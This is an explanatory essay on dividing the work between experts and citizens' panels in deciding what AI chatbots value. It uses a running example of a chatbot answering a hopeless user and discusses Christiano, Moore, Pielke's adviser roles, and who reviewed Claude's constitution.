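# Dividing the work between experts and the public in deciding what AI systems value

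## Who sets an AI system's values, and where experts and the public come in

Hybrid designs give specialists and members of the public different jobs in deciding how AI systems should behave. Specialists supply the facts and the workable options. Members of the public, usually a small group that organisers pick partly by lot, say what the system should aim at and what it must not do. Public bodies have used this kind of procedure for decades on subjects such as transport and new technologies, and AI developers have begun to try it on their own products.

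Those products are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge amount of human writing. It can then imitate a doctor, a salesman or a bully, but doesn't consistently favor any of them. The developer trains it further to answer in some ways and not others, for example more bluntly or more gently, and with or without a warning. Here, an AI system's "values" are the priorities that show in its answers when two considerations conflict. Whether the system holds them in any deeper sense doesn't affect who chose them.

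### How values enter a language model

Developers set a model's values in several ways, usually in combination. The most visible is a *model specification*, a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document separates hard rules, which no user or outside developer can switch off, from defaults, which they can. The norm against abuse is a default, so the model should generally mock a user who asks it to, but a hard rule bars it from helping a user make a bomb. Anthropic's counterpart relies less on rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say that they generally prefer to cultivate judgment, and that firm rules make most sense where mistakes would be very serious or where people would otherwise have a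 reason to manipulate the model.

A specification affects the model only through training. Developers can train the model on the text of the rules so that it reasons about them before it answers, but a more common method uses people's ratings. Raters see two answers to the same message and pick the better one. The developer uses a large number of these picks to train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that fits them. In the standard version, if answers A and B have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), so if A scores one point higher, raters should pick it about 73 per cent of the time. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores. Raters are not asked to state principles in this procedure, but their tastes and the instructions staff gave them influence the model through thousands of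 small choices.

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers also use another model to grade answers. The grader reads the user's message, the chatbot's answer, and either a set of written rules or a *rubric*, a marking scheme that assigns points to particular features. A rubric for conversations about distress might add two points for acknowledging what the user said, add three for asking about immediate danger, and subtract two for lecturing. These technical-looking weights are in effect a ranking of what matters, and a staff member who changes a three to a one changes how every answer under that rubric is graded.

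None of these routes is reliable. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not fully match the Model Spec. Training can lag behind the text, accidentally teach something that contradicts it, or produce the right answers in practice cases for reasons that fail in new ones. Persuading a developer to change the wording of a specification therefore does not guarantee that the model will behave accordingly.

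### Who writes the specifications

AI developers' own staff still write the documents that set out their systems' values. At OpenAI, any employee may comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and dozens have contributed text. A group drawn from research, product, safety, policy, legal and other departments approves the final updates. Outside feedback, including a survey of the public, is one of several inputs. For Claude's constitution, Anthropic names Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors, lists "several Claude models" among the contributors and thanks external reviewers. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority on its vision for Claude and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it.

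The practical case for this arrangement is that model behaviour is complicated. By OpenAI's own account, nobody can hold all of it in their head, together with the training process and the consequences. An outsider who proposes a sensible-sounding rule may not know how it would affect many unrelated conversations. But the same publication contains the best argument for involving other people. Asked why a very capable model could not work out the right behaviour for itself, OpenAI replies that "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in matters of ethics. If so, intelligence does not qualify employees to make those tradeoffs either, and knowing how to train a model gives them no special standing to decide how much risk its users should be free to run.

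### A running example: the user who feels hopeless

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they feel hopeless. How should it answer? It could listen and ask questions, give the number of a crisis line, or urge the user to see a doctor. Some designs might go further and alert a human reviewer or a relative.

Part of this is factual. Clinicians, researchers and engineers can gather evidence on which replies leave people safer or less distressed a week later, how often giving a crisis number leads someone to call and how often it ends the conversation, and how well a model can distinguish passing gloom from immediate danger using only a few lines of text. Guesses from the public don't help answer these questions.

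The remaining part concerns what people want protected and what they would give up to protect it. In a hypothetical case, 10 out of 1,000 users who write that they feel hopeless are in immediate danger. An automatic alarm at its sensitive setting catches 8 of the 10, but also brings a stranger into the private conversations of 50 people who were never at risk. At a stricter setting, it catches 5 and intrudes on 10. Experts can estimate these figures and can add that some users will stop confiding in the chatbot once they know about the alarm. But they cannot determine from the figures whether reaching three more people in danger justifies 40 more intrusions, because that depends on how much weight protection should have relative to privacy and autonomy (a person's right to run their own life).

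Questions of fact are hard to separate from questions of value. "Which answers help" is a factual question only after someone has decided what counts as help, which could mean fewer deaths, less distress, or a user who feels that somebody listened.

In Anthropic's document, Askell and colleagues consider a similar rule, which would train Claude to recommend professional help whenever an emotional topic comes up, even in the unusual cases where that does not serve the person. They worry that Claude would learn a broader lesson, that it is the kind of entity that protects itself before it attends to the person it is talking to. Specialists could test this prediction about training. But Askell and colleagues are choosing aims when they also ask Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives and to care for their long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. They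 leave it largely to Claude to balance these aims in each conversation. OpenAI's distinction between hard rules and defaults raises the same issue. A user can have the chatbot just listen if "suggest professional help" is a default, but not if it is a hard rule.

### Mini-publics and the experts who serve them

Most respondents to a public survey on these questions would never have thought about them before, so hybrid designs often use a *mini-public*: a small group of ordinary people, usually chosen partly by lot to resemble the population, who learn about an issue and discuss it before they judge. Citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies are mini-publics. The members of a mini-public form the *lay panel*, and *organisers* commission, design, staff and report the process.

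In selection by lot, or *sortition*, organisers typically send invitations to randomly chosen people or addresses, then draw the panel from those who accept, so that its mix of ages, education and other traits is close to that of the population. This is meant to stop the most motivated people from filling the panel. It succeeds only partly, because anyone can decline the invitation, and a panel of 100 would be a rough sample even if nobody did. Some organisers also exclude insiders. *Experts in deliberation*, by the practitioner Walker, describes how the Greater Cambridge Citizens' Assembly excluded elected representatives, council staff who worked on transport, environment or planning, employees of political parties, and the staff and board members of organisations campaigning on those issues. By the same reasoning, a panel on chatbots would exclude people who work for AI developers.

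Panel members, whom organisers choose for their lack of specialist knowledge, get that knowledge from two sources. *Briefing materials* are the written or filmed information they receive before they discuss, and *expert witnesses* are specialists who inform the panel and answer its questions but have no vote. Walker describes the witness's role with an old saying, "on tap, not on top". Once experts have given their evidence, they should speak only when the panel speaks to them, and a neutral witness should not recommend a solution. Wise Democracy's *Expertise on Tap (Not on Top)*, one of a deck of cards for designers of public deliberation, gives the reasoning. Experts can say what is likely to happen under each option, but a decision also requires preferring one outcome to another, and in a democracy the community's preferences are the ones that count.

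People often credit the phrase "on tap, not on top" to Winston Churchill. NBR's *Scientific experts should be 'on tap' not 'on top'* (2017) says only that he "is reported to have said" it. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Winston Churchill* gives the wording as "Scientists should be on tap, but not on top" and cites page 127 of *Twenty-One Years*, a 1964 memoir by his son Randolph. A family recollection published late in Churchill's life is weaker evidence than a speech or a letter. Churchill certainly held the view, though. Langworth's *Churchill, Wells, and Government by “Experts”* reproduces a 1901 letter that does not contain the phrase, but in which Churchill told the novelist H. G. Wells that "Expert knowledge is limited knowledge" and that the plain man, who knows only what hurts, is a safer guide.

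The phrase has other possible origins. A contributor to Prospect's *How many technocrats can we stand?* (2014) learned it from a former boss, a retired group captain, as a Royal Air Force saying. The political theorist Harold Laski is another possible source, because his 1931 essay on the limitations of the expert argues much the same thing, and Administrative Law Matters' *Harold Laski on Experts and Expertise* uses the phrase to sum up his point. But the footnote there cites Marver Bernstein's 1955 book *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, which would put the phrase in print nine years before Randolph Churchill's memoir. Some accounts credit the Irish writer and editor George William Russell, as early as about 1910, but that attribution is best treated as unverified. The phrase was most likely a common saying that Churchill repeated, if he used it at all.

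### Six steps, and who holds them

The tag concerns how experts behave in the room, but much of what decides the outcome happens before the panel meets or after it finishes. Any hybrid process has six steps, and the lay panel usually controls two of them.

| Step | What happens | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Someone decides what the panel will answer, and in what words | Organisers, with the developer or public body that pays |
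| Briefing | The panel reads the materials and hears witnesses | Organisers and the experts they invite |
| Deliberating | Members discuss the issue and question the witnesses | The lay panel, with facilitators |
| Reaching a conclusion | Members vote, rank options or agree on a text | The lay panel, under rules that organisers set |
| Translating it into rules | Someone turns the conclusion into specification text, rubrics and training examples | The developer's staff |
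| Deciding whether to adopt them | Someone accepts, amends or shelves the result | The developer |

The example of the hopeless user shows how much discretion the outer steps leave. "How can a chatbot keep distressed users safe?" and "When may a chatbot override what a distressed user asks for?" could both be asked about the same conversation, but a panel would probably lean towards protection under the first and autonomy under the second. Presenting a question so that some considerations stand out more than others is called *framing*. The briefing can influence the panel in a similar way. A pack that opens with deaths a chatbot might have prevented sets up a different discussion from one that opens with people whose private messages reached their employer. Wise Democracy strongly favours making expertise available on request, but warns that briefings can skew readers' thinking even when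 no expert is present.

Organisers have partial remedies. Walker notes that they often consult a group representing several interests when choosing experts, and that the panel may ask for kinds of expertise nobody had planned to provide. She calls such requests a headache for organisers but a good way to give the panel more ownership of the process.

Those remedies address the briefing but do little about what follows the vote. If the panel concludes that a chatbot should respect a hopeless user's wish to be left alone unless a life is at risk, a member of the developer's staff must then decide which words count as a sign of risk, whether the result is a hard rule or a default, and how many points a grader takes off when the chatbot repeats a crisis number to someone who has already refused it. OpenAI says much of the work on its Model Spec is already this sort of translation, in which writers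 make existing policy simpler and more consistent while trying to keep its intent. When the policy comes from a panel, its members are no longer there to correct a draft that departs from what they meant.

The main objection to hybrid designs is that experts and organisers may keep the real power, because they choose the question, write the briefing and turn the answer into rules. The public's vote may then do little more than approve a decision that others have largely made.

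## Ends for the public, means for the experts

Plato thought that governing well requires a division of labour and that democracy cannot accommodate one. Thomas Christiano, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, has argued for more than twenty years that democracy can. In *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), his chapter in the collection *Deliberative Systems*, he writes that citizens are "in the driver's seat" as long as they choose the basic aims of their society and the rest of the political system faithfully pursues them. He mentions citizens' juries as a small-scale example.

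### Why citizens should choose the aims

Christiano uses "basic aims" to mean everything people value for its own sake and the trade-offs between those things. An aim can be a goal, such as fewer suicides, or a limit on how anyone may pursue a goal, such as a ban on reading private messages. Because aims include trade-offs, people who want a chatbot to protect its users and to leave them alone must also decide what it should do when it can't do both.

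He argues for giving this choice to everyone partly because people come to understand their own values and interests largely through everyday life. Working out which policy will achieve an aim, by contrast, takes a great deal of social science, and learning it is a full-time job. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that a single voter has little self-interested reason to study the issues, because one vote has almost no chance of changing an election result.

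Christiano thinks some people are better judges of values than others, and his other argument allows for this. There is no generally accepted test of that skill, so any official ranking of citizens by moral competence would be disputed. *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (Prijić-Samaržija, 2015) quotes Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), where he writes that if the well-educated had more political power, many people would inevitably see it as giving the interests of the well-educated more weight.

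Christiano also thinks that people's backgrounds and interests shape their choice of aims more than they shape scientific theories, so an equal vote matters more for aims than for theories. The difference is one of degree. He accepts that research can reflect the interests of whoever funds or produces it, especially in the social sciences, so he gives citizens some influence over research too. Citizens' associations can put neglected problems on the experts' agenda and point out where a theory conflicts with long experience.

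### What keeps the experts faithful

Christiano admits that the whole scheme rests on "a very big if". Experts and officials have to pursue the citizens' aims and not their own, and their decisions must not disregard the best available science, a property he calls truth sensitivity. He describes four mechanisms that can help with both:

- **Solidarity.** People can trust experts who share their aims or background, as members of a patients' association might trust a researcher who has the same illness.
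- **Overlapping understanding.** An economist explains a model to a policy analyst, who explains it to a politician or journalist, who explains it to citizens. Each understands part of what the previous person knows. Some content drops out along the way, occasionally including what a listener would need to choose between rival theories.
- **Competition.** Experts attached to rival parties and groups have a motive to expose one another's mistakes.
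- **Sanctions.** Exposure has a price. Researchers lose their reputation, advisers lose their access, and a party can lose office.

When these mechanisms work, the expert community rules out theories that lack substantial support among its members. Politicians and citizens then choose from the remaining theories, even if they cannot say why their choice is better than the alternatives. Christiano accepts that this choice may be fairly arbitrary. He is describing how a political system could work. He says that the evidence is incomplete and that parties and interest groups in his own society do not adequately represent all its sectors.

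These mechanisms are harder to apply in an AI company than in a national legislature. The engineers and clinicians who advise a panel on the hopeless user may all work for the developer or depend on it for data. Outside researchers can't show that an alarm misses more people than the developer's staff claim if they can't see the conversation logs. The panel also can't dismiss anyone once it has disbanded after its last session. Organisers would have to provide the competition and sanctions themselves, perhaps by giving outside researchers access to the data and reconvening the panel a year later.

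The philosopher Jason Brennan, a critic of democracy, doubts that even in ordinary politics citizens could tell whether the experts had served them. In *Values-Only Voting?* (2017), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he compares Christiano's citizens to a yacht owner who names the destination and leaves the sailing to a captain. The owner can see whether the yacht has arrived in Bermuda or in Haiti, but voters often can't judge results so easily. If they elect a Full Employment Party and unemployment doubles within four years, the party may have failed, or it may have done as well as anyone could have in terrible conditions. To tell which, voters need the social science that Christiano says they lack, or the ability to pick out the experts who have it. Brennan adds that if voters were good at that, there would probably be no need to leave the means to experts.

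A panel would face the same problem with a chatbot. If more users died by suicide in the year after the developer introduced an alarm, the alarm might have driven people away from help, or it might have prevented an even larger rise.

Christiano had conceded part of this before Brennan's post appeared. In his replies to critics, *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), he credits Prijić-Samaržija with persuading him that citizens need both reliable experts and reasonable grounds for confidence that someone is pursuing their aims. He had resisted this because he thought it would require citizens to know much of what experts know. Prijić-Samaržija argued that citizens need evidence about the procedure and the people involved, such as whether rival experts are checking each other's work. Citizens don't have to understand the science to notice when those rivals raise an alarm.

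This answers Brennan only in part, because silence from the critics is reassuring only if they had both the information and a motive to speak. Even then, Christiano claims only that it gives confidence that the expert opinion behind a policy is "at least not seriously deficient", so the policy could still be much worse than the best one available.

### Three ways to contest expert claims

If the split depends on someone raising the alarm, it matters who can raise it. The political theorist Alfred Moore takes up this problem in *Three Models of Democratic Expertise* (2020), arguing that experts rarely have finished answers to give the public on messy policy questions. They choose what evidence to look for and how to weigh it, and a democracy needs ways to examine those choices.

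In *representative expertise*, elected politicians question and supervise experts on behalf of citizens, who need only report what is going wrong in their lives. Moore quotes John Dewey's remark that the person who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. *Participatory expertise* brings citizens and experts together directly, for example in a mini-public. This demands far more of the participating citizens, who must learn enough to question and weigh specialist claims, though not enough to do the specialists' work. Other people may then trust the panel's judgement because its members resemble them and have studied the matter.

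*Associative expertise* is the knowledge that groups with a cause, such as charities, advocacy organisations and social movements, acquire and use for their members. Moore's example is AIDS activists, who learned enough about clinical trials to dispute what counted as good science. They also had leverage because they could threaten not to cooperate with drug trials.

In the case of the hopeless user, an association might consist of people who have survived suicide attempts. It could hire a statistician to check the developer's figures. It could also object that the developer had measured the wrong thing, such as the number of calls to a crisis line when members care about whether anyone listened. Moore thinks associations are better than politicians or panels at challenging experts' categories in this way. But associations openly take sides, and designers of mini-publics often exclude their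 members. A panel that does so loses some of its best-informed critics unless it hears from them as witnesses. Borrowing terms from the political scientist Roger Pielke, Moore says that panels want experts to act as "honest brokers" of the options, while associations want them to be "issue advocates".

Moore also identifies a problem with Christiano's filter, which works only if outsiders can see what the experts agree on. Public challenges can obscure a real consensus, and experts know this, so they sometimes hide their doubts. Moore cites economists who privately admitted reservations about trade policy that they would not share publicly. He thinks discouraging challenges would make matters worse, because experts become trustworthy partly by having to answer them. In an earlier book, *Critical Elitism* (2017), he bases expert authority on the judgement of a public that has a real chance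 to protest, oppose and scrutinise.

### Testing the split on the hopeless user

The argument so far depends on a panel being able to state its aims and hand them over. The alarm for users who say they feel hopeless is a good test of this. Its sensitive setting reaches 8 of the 10 people in danger but makes 50 needless intrusions, while its strict setting reaches 5 and makes 10 needless intrusions.

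Suppose the panel can agree on a number, w, for how many needless intrusions it would accept in order to reach one more person in danger. Each setting then gets a score, which is w times the number of people reached, minus the number of needless intrusions:

| Option | Score | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0 | w is below 2 |
| Strict setting | 5w − 10 | w is between 2 and about 13 |
| Sensitive setting | 8w − 50 | w is above about 13 |

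Suppose engineers later find a setting that catches 7 people and intrudes on 25, so that its score is 7w − 25. If the panel had settled on w = 10, the new setting would score 45, against 40 for the strict one and 30 for the sensitive one, and the developer could adopt it without asking the panel again. This is the split at its best, because the public supplies one judgement of value and experts do everything else. Christiano asks for roughly this when he says that citizens must decide on "trade-off schedules" for cases of conflict.

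But nobody arrives at a panel with a value for w. Members would want to know who reads the flagged messages, what happens to the person afterwards, and how many users stop confiding in the chatbot. A member who starts with an absolute ban on strangers reading private conversations might drop it on learning that it would prevent anyone from reaching the ten people in danger. Another might become more protective of privacy on learning that the reviewer can send the police. Brennan argues more generally that people can't form reasonable views about how to weigh, for example, environmental protection against economic growth until they know something about how much of one must be given up to get more of the other.

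He is right, and this is a serious objection to asking for aims before anyone has discussed means. It is a weaker objection to letting the public choose the aims, because expert witnesses can explain the trade-offs to a panel.

Brennan also doubts that ordinary people are competent to judge values. He says that biases and partisanship distort their thinking about values as much as about facts, and that many students in introductory political philosophy courses can't grasp the most basic issues even with their grades at stake. But a student who doesn't understand a theory of justice can still have a considered view about how much privacy to give up for safety.

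Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, answers this kind of scepticism with evidence about how voters fare. Between 30 and 60 per cent of people get basic questions about politics wrong in surveys. They do about as badly on questions about the food they eat and the machines they use, yet they manage reasonably well because they can rely on other people's knowledge. Groups that gained the vote also tended to have their interests better served. Christiano cites the economic historian Gavin Wright, who argues that the US Voting Rights Act of 1965 did much to improve the economic fortunes of Black southerners and of poor whites. These gains are good evidence that people can use political power to advance their own interests over decades, but only indirect evidence of how well a hundred people would weigh strangers' privacy over a few weekends.

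In *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011) and earlier work, the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher argues that a society's research priorities should match what people with different outlooks would want after experts had tutored them and they had learned about one another's needs. Informed changes of mind are therefore part of his standard. For example, people who have just heard about the alarm might ask researchers to make it more accurate. After listening to users whom a false alarm had exposed, they might prefer research on replies that keep a distressed person talking.

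Kitcher's standard describes a hypothetical conversation, so someone has to estimate how it would end or hold a real one with particular tutors. Prijić-Samaržija places him among those who seek consensus through repeated rounds in which people adapt their beliefs to those of others who know more. Tutors can change what people want as well as what they know, and it can be hard to tell whether someone has learned a fact or adopted a tutor's priorities.

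Value judgements also arise in work that looks purely technical. A trial might find no clear benefit from giving a crisis number to users who feel hopeless, but include too few people in immediate danger to rule out a benefit for them. The researchers must then decide whether this is enough evidence to stop giving the number. People may die if they are wrong to stop, and the chatbot will keep irritating thousands of users for no benefit if they are wrong to continue. Moore calls this *inductive risk*, a term he takes from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Anyone who accepts a claim risks being wrong, and how much risk is reasonable depends on how bad the error would be. The researchers have to choose a standard of proof, and they can't do so using statistics alone.

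Two measures can also have the same score but differ in ways that people care about. An alarm might alert a trained reviewer or the user's mother, and a panel that had supplied only a value for w would have authorised either. Members could add a rule against contacting relatives, but they would probably think of it only after somebody told them that contacting relatives was an option.

A vague aim avoids these complications by leaving them to the experts. If the panel asks for a chatbot that is "supportive but keeps people safe", the developer's staff could defend every option in the table. Christiano therefore requires aims to be "reasonably determinate". But the more precise the panel tries to be, the more it needs the knowledge of means that the division of labour was supposed to leave to the experts.

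Precision doesn't remove the experts' influence either. Ivanković (2015), in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, grants that citizens know their own values but asks whether they can express them reliably. Framing can change their answers even when the choice is the same. A panel might settle on a higher w after hearing that the strict setting "misses five people in danger" than after hearing that it "finds five". Christiano agrees that framing can threaten the heart of democratic decision-making. He hopes open argument between opponents will reduce the opportunities for manipulation, but acknowledges that this reply needs much more work.

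### A revisable exchange

Ends and means can't be strictly separated in these cases. One response is to stop dividing the work that way. Miščević (2020), in *The Limits of Expertism*, argues that people can't easily reach consensus about goals and values, and that experts and laypeople should therefore deliberate together about decisions. Disagreement about goals is a reason to let people vote on them, but it doesn't follow that specialists should help choose them. In a joint discussion, people would give a psychiatrist's personal view about privacy some extra weight because of her clinical knowledge, though she has no special claim to be right about it.

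A better response keeps the public's final say over aims and lets the aims change. Christiano has moved toward this view. In his 2019 article he calls the model in which citizens simply choose aims "incomplete", and adds that citizens may rethink their aims once society has done what it can to achieve them and they can see the result.

For the alarm, the panel would begin by provisionally ranking safety, privacy and autonomy. Specialists would then present workable options, the likely drawbacks of each, and the judgement calls they had made, such as how much evidence they had required before ruling an option out. The panel could change its ranking, reject a judgement call or ask for a different option. Some months after release, the same panel or a new one would review the results and decide whether to keep the original choice. Experts would advise at every stage, but only the lay members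 would vote on which drawbacks to accept.

Each extra round also gives the specialists another chance to steer the panel. A revisable exchange therefore needs Christiano's competition and sanctions even more than a strict split would. In particular, it needs witnesses who disagree with each other and data that people outside the company can check.

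## The roles an expert adviser can take

Disagreement among witnesses helps a panel only if its members can tell what each witness is trying to do, such as answer their questions or win their votes. Moore took the terms "honest broker" and "issue advocate" from Roger Pielke Jr., whose book *The Honest Broker* (2007) sorts advisers along these lines.

### Four roles and two tests

The scheme, which Pielke restates in the online essay *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, has four roles. The *pure scientist* does research and prefers to stay out of decisions. Pielke doubts that such people exist, since funders expect research to be relevant. The *science arbiter* answers a decision-maker's factual questions. The *issue advocate* tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option. The *honest broker of policy alternatives* tries to clarify or widen the choice, much as a travel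 website shows customers where they could go without telling them where they should.

A panel deciding on the alarm for users who feel hopeless might hear the following:

| Role | What the adviser tells the panel |
|---|---|
| Pure scientist | What research has found about hopelessness and suicide, with no reference to the alarm |
| Science arbiter | "You asked about the strict setting. It reaches 5 of the 10 people in danger and makes 10 needless intrusions." |
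| Issue advocate | "Choose the sensitive setting. Three more people in danger matter more than 40 more intrusions." |
| Honest broker | The likely results of having no alarm, a strict one or a sensitive one, and of a design nobody had mentioned, which asks the user's permission before a reviewer reads anything |

Pielke adds a fifth role, the *stealth issue advocate*, who argues for an outcome while posing as a pure scientist or an arbiter. This adviser might tell the panel that "the evidence shows the sensitive setting is the safe choice", having privately decided that reaching more people matters more than intruding on fewer. If the panel accepts the claim as science, it lets the adviser make a value judgment that was the panel's to make.

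To help choose a role, an adviser can ask whether the people deciding share the relevant values and how uncertain the facts are. Pielke (2007) explains these two tests in the chapter *Values* with a thought experiment about "tornado politics" and "abortion politics", which a review in American Scientist (2008) retells. About fifty people in an auditorium learn that a tornado is approaching. They all want to survive, so they need to know when, where and how hard it will strike before deciding whether to shelter in the basement. If the same people had to decide whether to permit abortion in their community, no amount of new knowledge would bring the opposing sides to agree.

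An arbiter is enough when people share the relevant values and the facts are fairly certain. Dotson's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* (2022) explains that when values are in dispute and uncertainty is high, the expert can be either an advocate or a broker. *The Honest Broker* (2014), a set of slides from the French computing research institute Inria, adds that the conditions for science to settle a decision are rarely met, and that these two kinds of politics often mix.

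The case of the alarm calls for more than one role. Panel members disagree about privacy, and nobody knows how many users will stop confiding in the chatbot. But everyone wants a crisis number that somebody answers at three in the morning, and an arbiter can find out which numbers qualify. A psychiatrist might therefore change roles several times in an afternoon. She should tell the panel before she switches, for example from reporting how many people the alarm misses to saying what she would do about it.

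The reviewer in American Scientist objects that the line between the two kinds of politics moves as knowledge grows. Climate science has made people less willing to treat burning a lot of fuel as a private matter. Technology can move the line too. If a chatbot could recognise immediate danger almost perfectly, hardly anyone who was safe would lose any privacy, and most of the dispute over the alarm would disappear. Until then, the panel can reject an adviser's claim that the choice of setting is purely technical.

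### What a broker leaves off the list

The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science* summarises the honest broker as someone who engages openly with the decision but has no stake or stated interest in the outcome. Even so, the broker has to choose which options to describe. A travel website can list flights because airlines publish timetables, but nobody publishes a list of everything a developer could do for users who feel hopeless. The broker will pick perhaps five or six possibilities, and will have good figures only for those that someone has already tried. The list would probably include two alarm settings, but might leave out paying for more crisis counsellors because that isn't a feature of a chatbot.

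Putting an option on the list can also make it look more feasible than it is. *Politics of anticipation* examines one such option in a study of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The option, a speculative technology, involves growing plants, burning them for energy, and capturing and storing the carbon released. The study concludes that the IPCC exercises a "world-making" power when it offers politicians new visions of the future that they could act on.

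The reviewer in American Scientist questions whether a longer list of options is desirable. In Britain, the 1984 Warnock report proposed allowing researchers to experiment on human embryos, under state regulation, for up to 14 days after fertilisation. The reviewer credits it with calming a bitter conflict of values by narrowing the options to one that most sides could accept. This is a good argument against assuming that advisers should always widen the choice, but it doesn't show that a committee's compromise should bind anyone. Advisers could offer the alarm panel a compromise, such as alerting a reviewer only when a user describes a plan, as long as the panel could also see the alternatives and vote the compromise down.

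In *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a 2008 review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Bruce Smith doubts that honest brokers exist. He calls an adviser with no institutional interest, agenda or prior values "a unicorn".

### Brokering in groups, and taking sides openly

Pielke largely agrees that individuals can't do the brokering, because everyone has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant to a policy. He recommends that committees do it instead, ideally authoritative ones with good connections to policymakers. Smith counters in a review that the IPCC, which Pielke accuses of stealth advocacy, is just the sort of broadly based committee that Pielke recommends as a safeguard against it.

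A panel therefore needs members with different priorities as well as different disciplines. A psychiatrist, an engineer and a statistician who all put safety first would produce a well-informed but lopsided list. A panel on the alarm would do better with a psychiatrist, a privacy lawyer and someone who has survived a suicide attempt, because they are likely to disagree about what matters.

Such a group could present its differences to the panel or settle them first. *On elephants and octopuses*, a paper on policy advice, calls the first approach *representative pluralism* and argues for the second, *integrative pluralism*, in which advisers combine their perspectives, including the value judgements in them, before they report. Integration gives a busy minister advice they can use, but it suits a lay panel less well, because weighing safety against privacy is the panel's own job. The advisers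 can still help by agreeing on the figures.

Advisers can also stop claiming to be neutral. Dotson borrows the political scientist Charles Lindblom's idea of the *thoughtful partisan*, who admits to serving some interests and values over others but tries to help opponents solve a shared problem. His example is the Toxics Use Reduction Institute in Massachusetts. Companies in the state pay fees for using toxic chemicals, and the institute's scientists help them find and adopt cheaper, less toxic substitutes. The scientists want fewer toxic chemicals, but companies that might have fought them became collaborators. A privacy campaigner could similarly help the alarm's engineers design the version that asks the user's permission first.

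Smith tells a story that supports open partisanship. At a conference in 2003, he asked the majority and minority staff directors of a congressional science committee whom they consulted most for scientific advice. Both named their favourite lobbyist. They said lobbyists gave them a fair account of both sides because a lobbyist caught giving bad information would be ruined. But a lobbyist expects to need the same staff next year, while a witness may never see the panel again. The panel would therefore need an opposing witness in the room to help keep advisers honest, as reputation does in Congress. An adviser who declares a position also reveals only which way they lean, so members still have to judge how far that has affected the evidence.

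### Are philosophers and clergy experts?

So far the advisers have mostly supplied facts. Moral philosophers and clergy claim to know something about right and wrong, but a hybrid design leaves moral judgments to the public.

A philosopher could help the alarm panel without telling it what to value. She might point out that adding up people reached and subtracting intrusions assumes that enough small intrusions can outweigh a life, and that a member who regards privacy as a right may reject that assumption before choosing any number. Members can test that argument for themselves. If she goes on to say that privacy is such a right, they have much less reason to defer to her training, because other well-trained philosophers disagree and nobody can check their verdicts against results the way one can check a weather forecast. Christiano's point that society has no accepted test of moral competence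 applies to professionals too.

Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher by training who helped write Claude's constitution, gives another reason for caution. Speaking for himself at Yale Law School, he said that philosophers often try to turn moral common sense into a system of rules, and that following those rules can work out worse than relying on intuition. He thinks the same is true of models, which already understand a good deal of moral common sense. If he is right, a general theory may be the least useful thing a philosopher can offer a developer.

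Clergy have a different kind of knowledge. A Catholic priest can report accurately what his tradition teaches, and he may have spent years with people in despair. He can explain, for example, why his church forbids him to reveal a confession, a real case of an absolute rule about privacy. But when he recommends that a chatbot follow that teaching, he speaks for one moral community among many.

Organisers can therefore choose a philosopher or priest by competence when they need specialist knowledge. But when these advisers put forward values they would like to see adopted, organisers have to ask who else has a stake and whether anyone is speaking for those people.

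### Who advised on Claude's constitution

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026. According to its acknowledgements, Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the text. Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, including those on honesty and on the hard constraints (the few things Claude must never do). Three other staff members, Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky, made significant contributions, and Claude models supplied some first-draft text.

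The acknowledgements also name 17 outside commenters. They include the philosopher Will MacAskill, the legal scholars Jonathan Zittrain and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Two are Catholic clergymen. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, identifies them as Father Brendan McGuire, a California pastor with a master's degree in computer science and mathematics, and Bishop Paul Tighe, who has a background in moral theology.

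Anthropic credits these people with "detailed feedback or discussion" but doesn't attribute specific recommendations to them, so their roles are partly guesswork. A reviewer who corrects a legal claim in a draft is acting as an arbiter, and one who presses for a different rule is acting as an advocate. Reviewers have less room to act as honest brokers, because staff have already chosen among the alternatives before they circulate a draft. Whatever their roles, the reviewers were advising Anthropic's staff, with no lay panel to hear any disagreements.

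Jordi Weinstock, a Harvard law lecturer and one of the 17, has since questioned the whole approach of training a model as one would raise a child. At a public discussion, he worried that making a model more humanlike amplifies some of the worst human traits (Harvard Gazette, *One effort to safeguard humanity*, 2026). The acknowledgements list his name but don't mention such doubts. Publishing reviewers' comments, with their permission, would show outsiders what Anthropic had heard and declined to act on.

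The list of commenters on Claude's constitution is strong on competence, but it is a much weaker sample of the people whose values are at stake, since the only two commenters with clerical titles belong to the same church. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the announcement that accompanied the document, blurs the difference between expertise and representation by listing theology with law and psychology among the fields whose experts Anthropic will probably consult on later versions.

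Anthropic widened its religious contacts during 2026. The Indian Express, citing American media, reports that the company invited 15 Catholic and Protestant leaders to advise on Claude's "moral and spiritual development" and held further meetings that included other traditions. Mois Navon, a rabbi who teaches AI ethics at Ben Gurion University, submitted a 35-page critique of the constitution from the perspective of his tradition. He acted as an open issue advocate, asking whose values Anthropic meant to instil.

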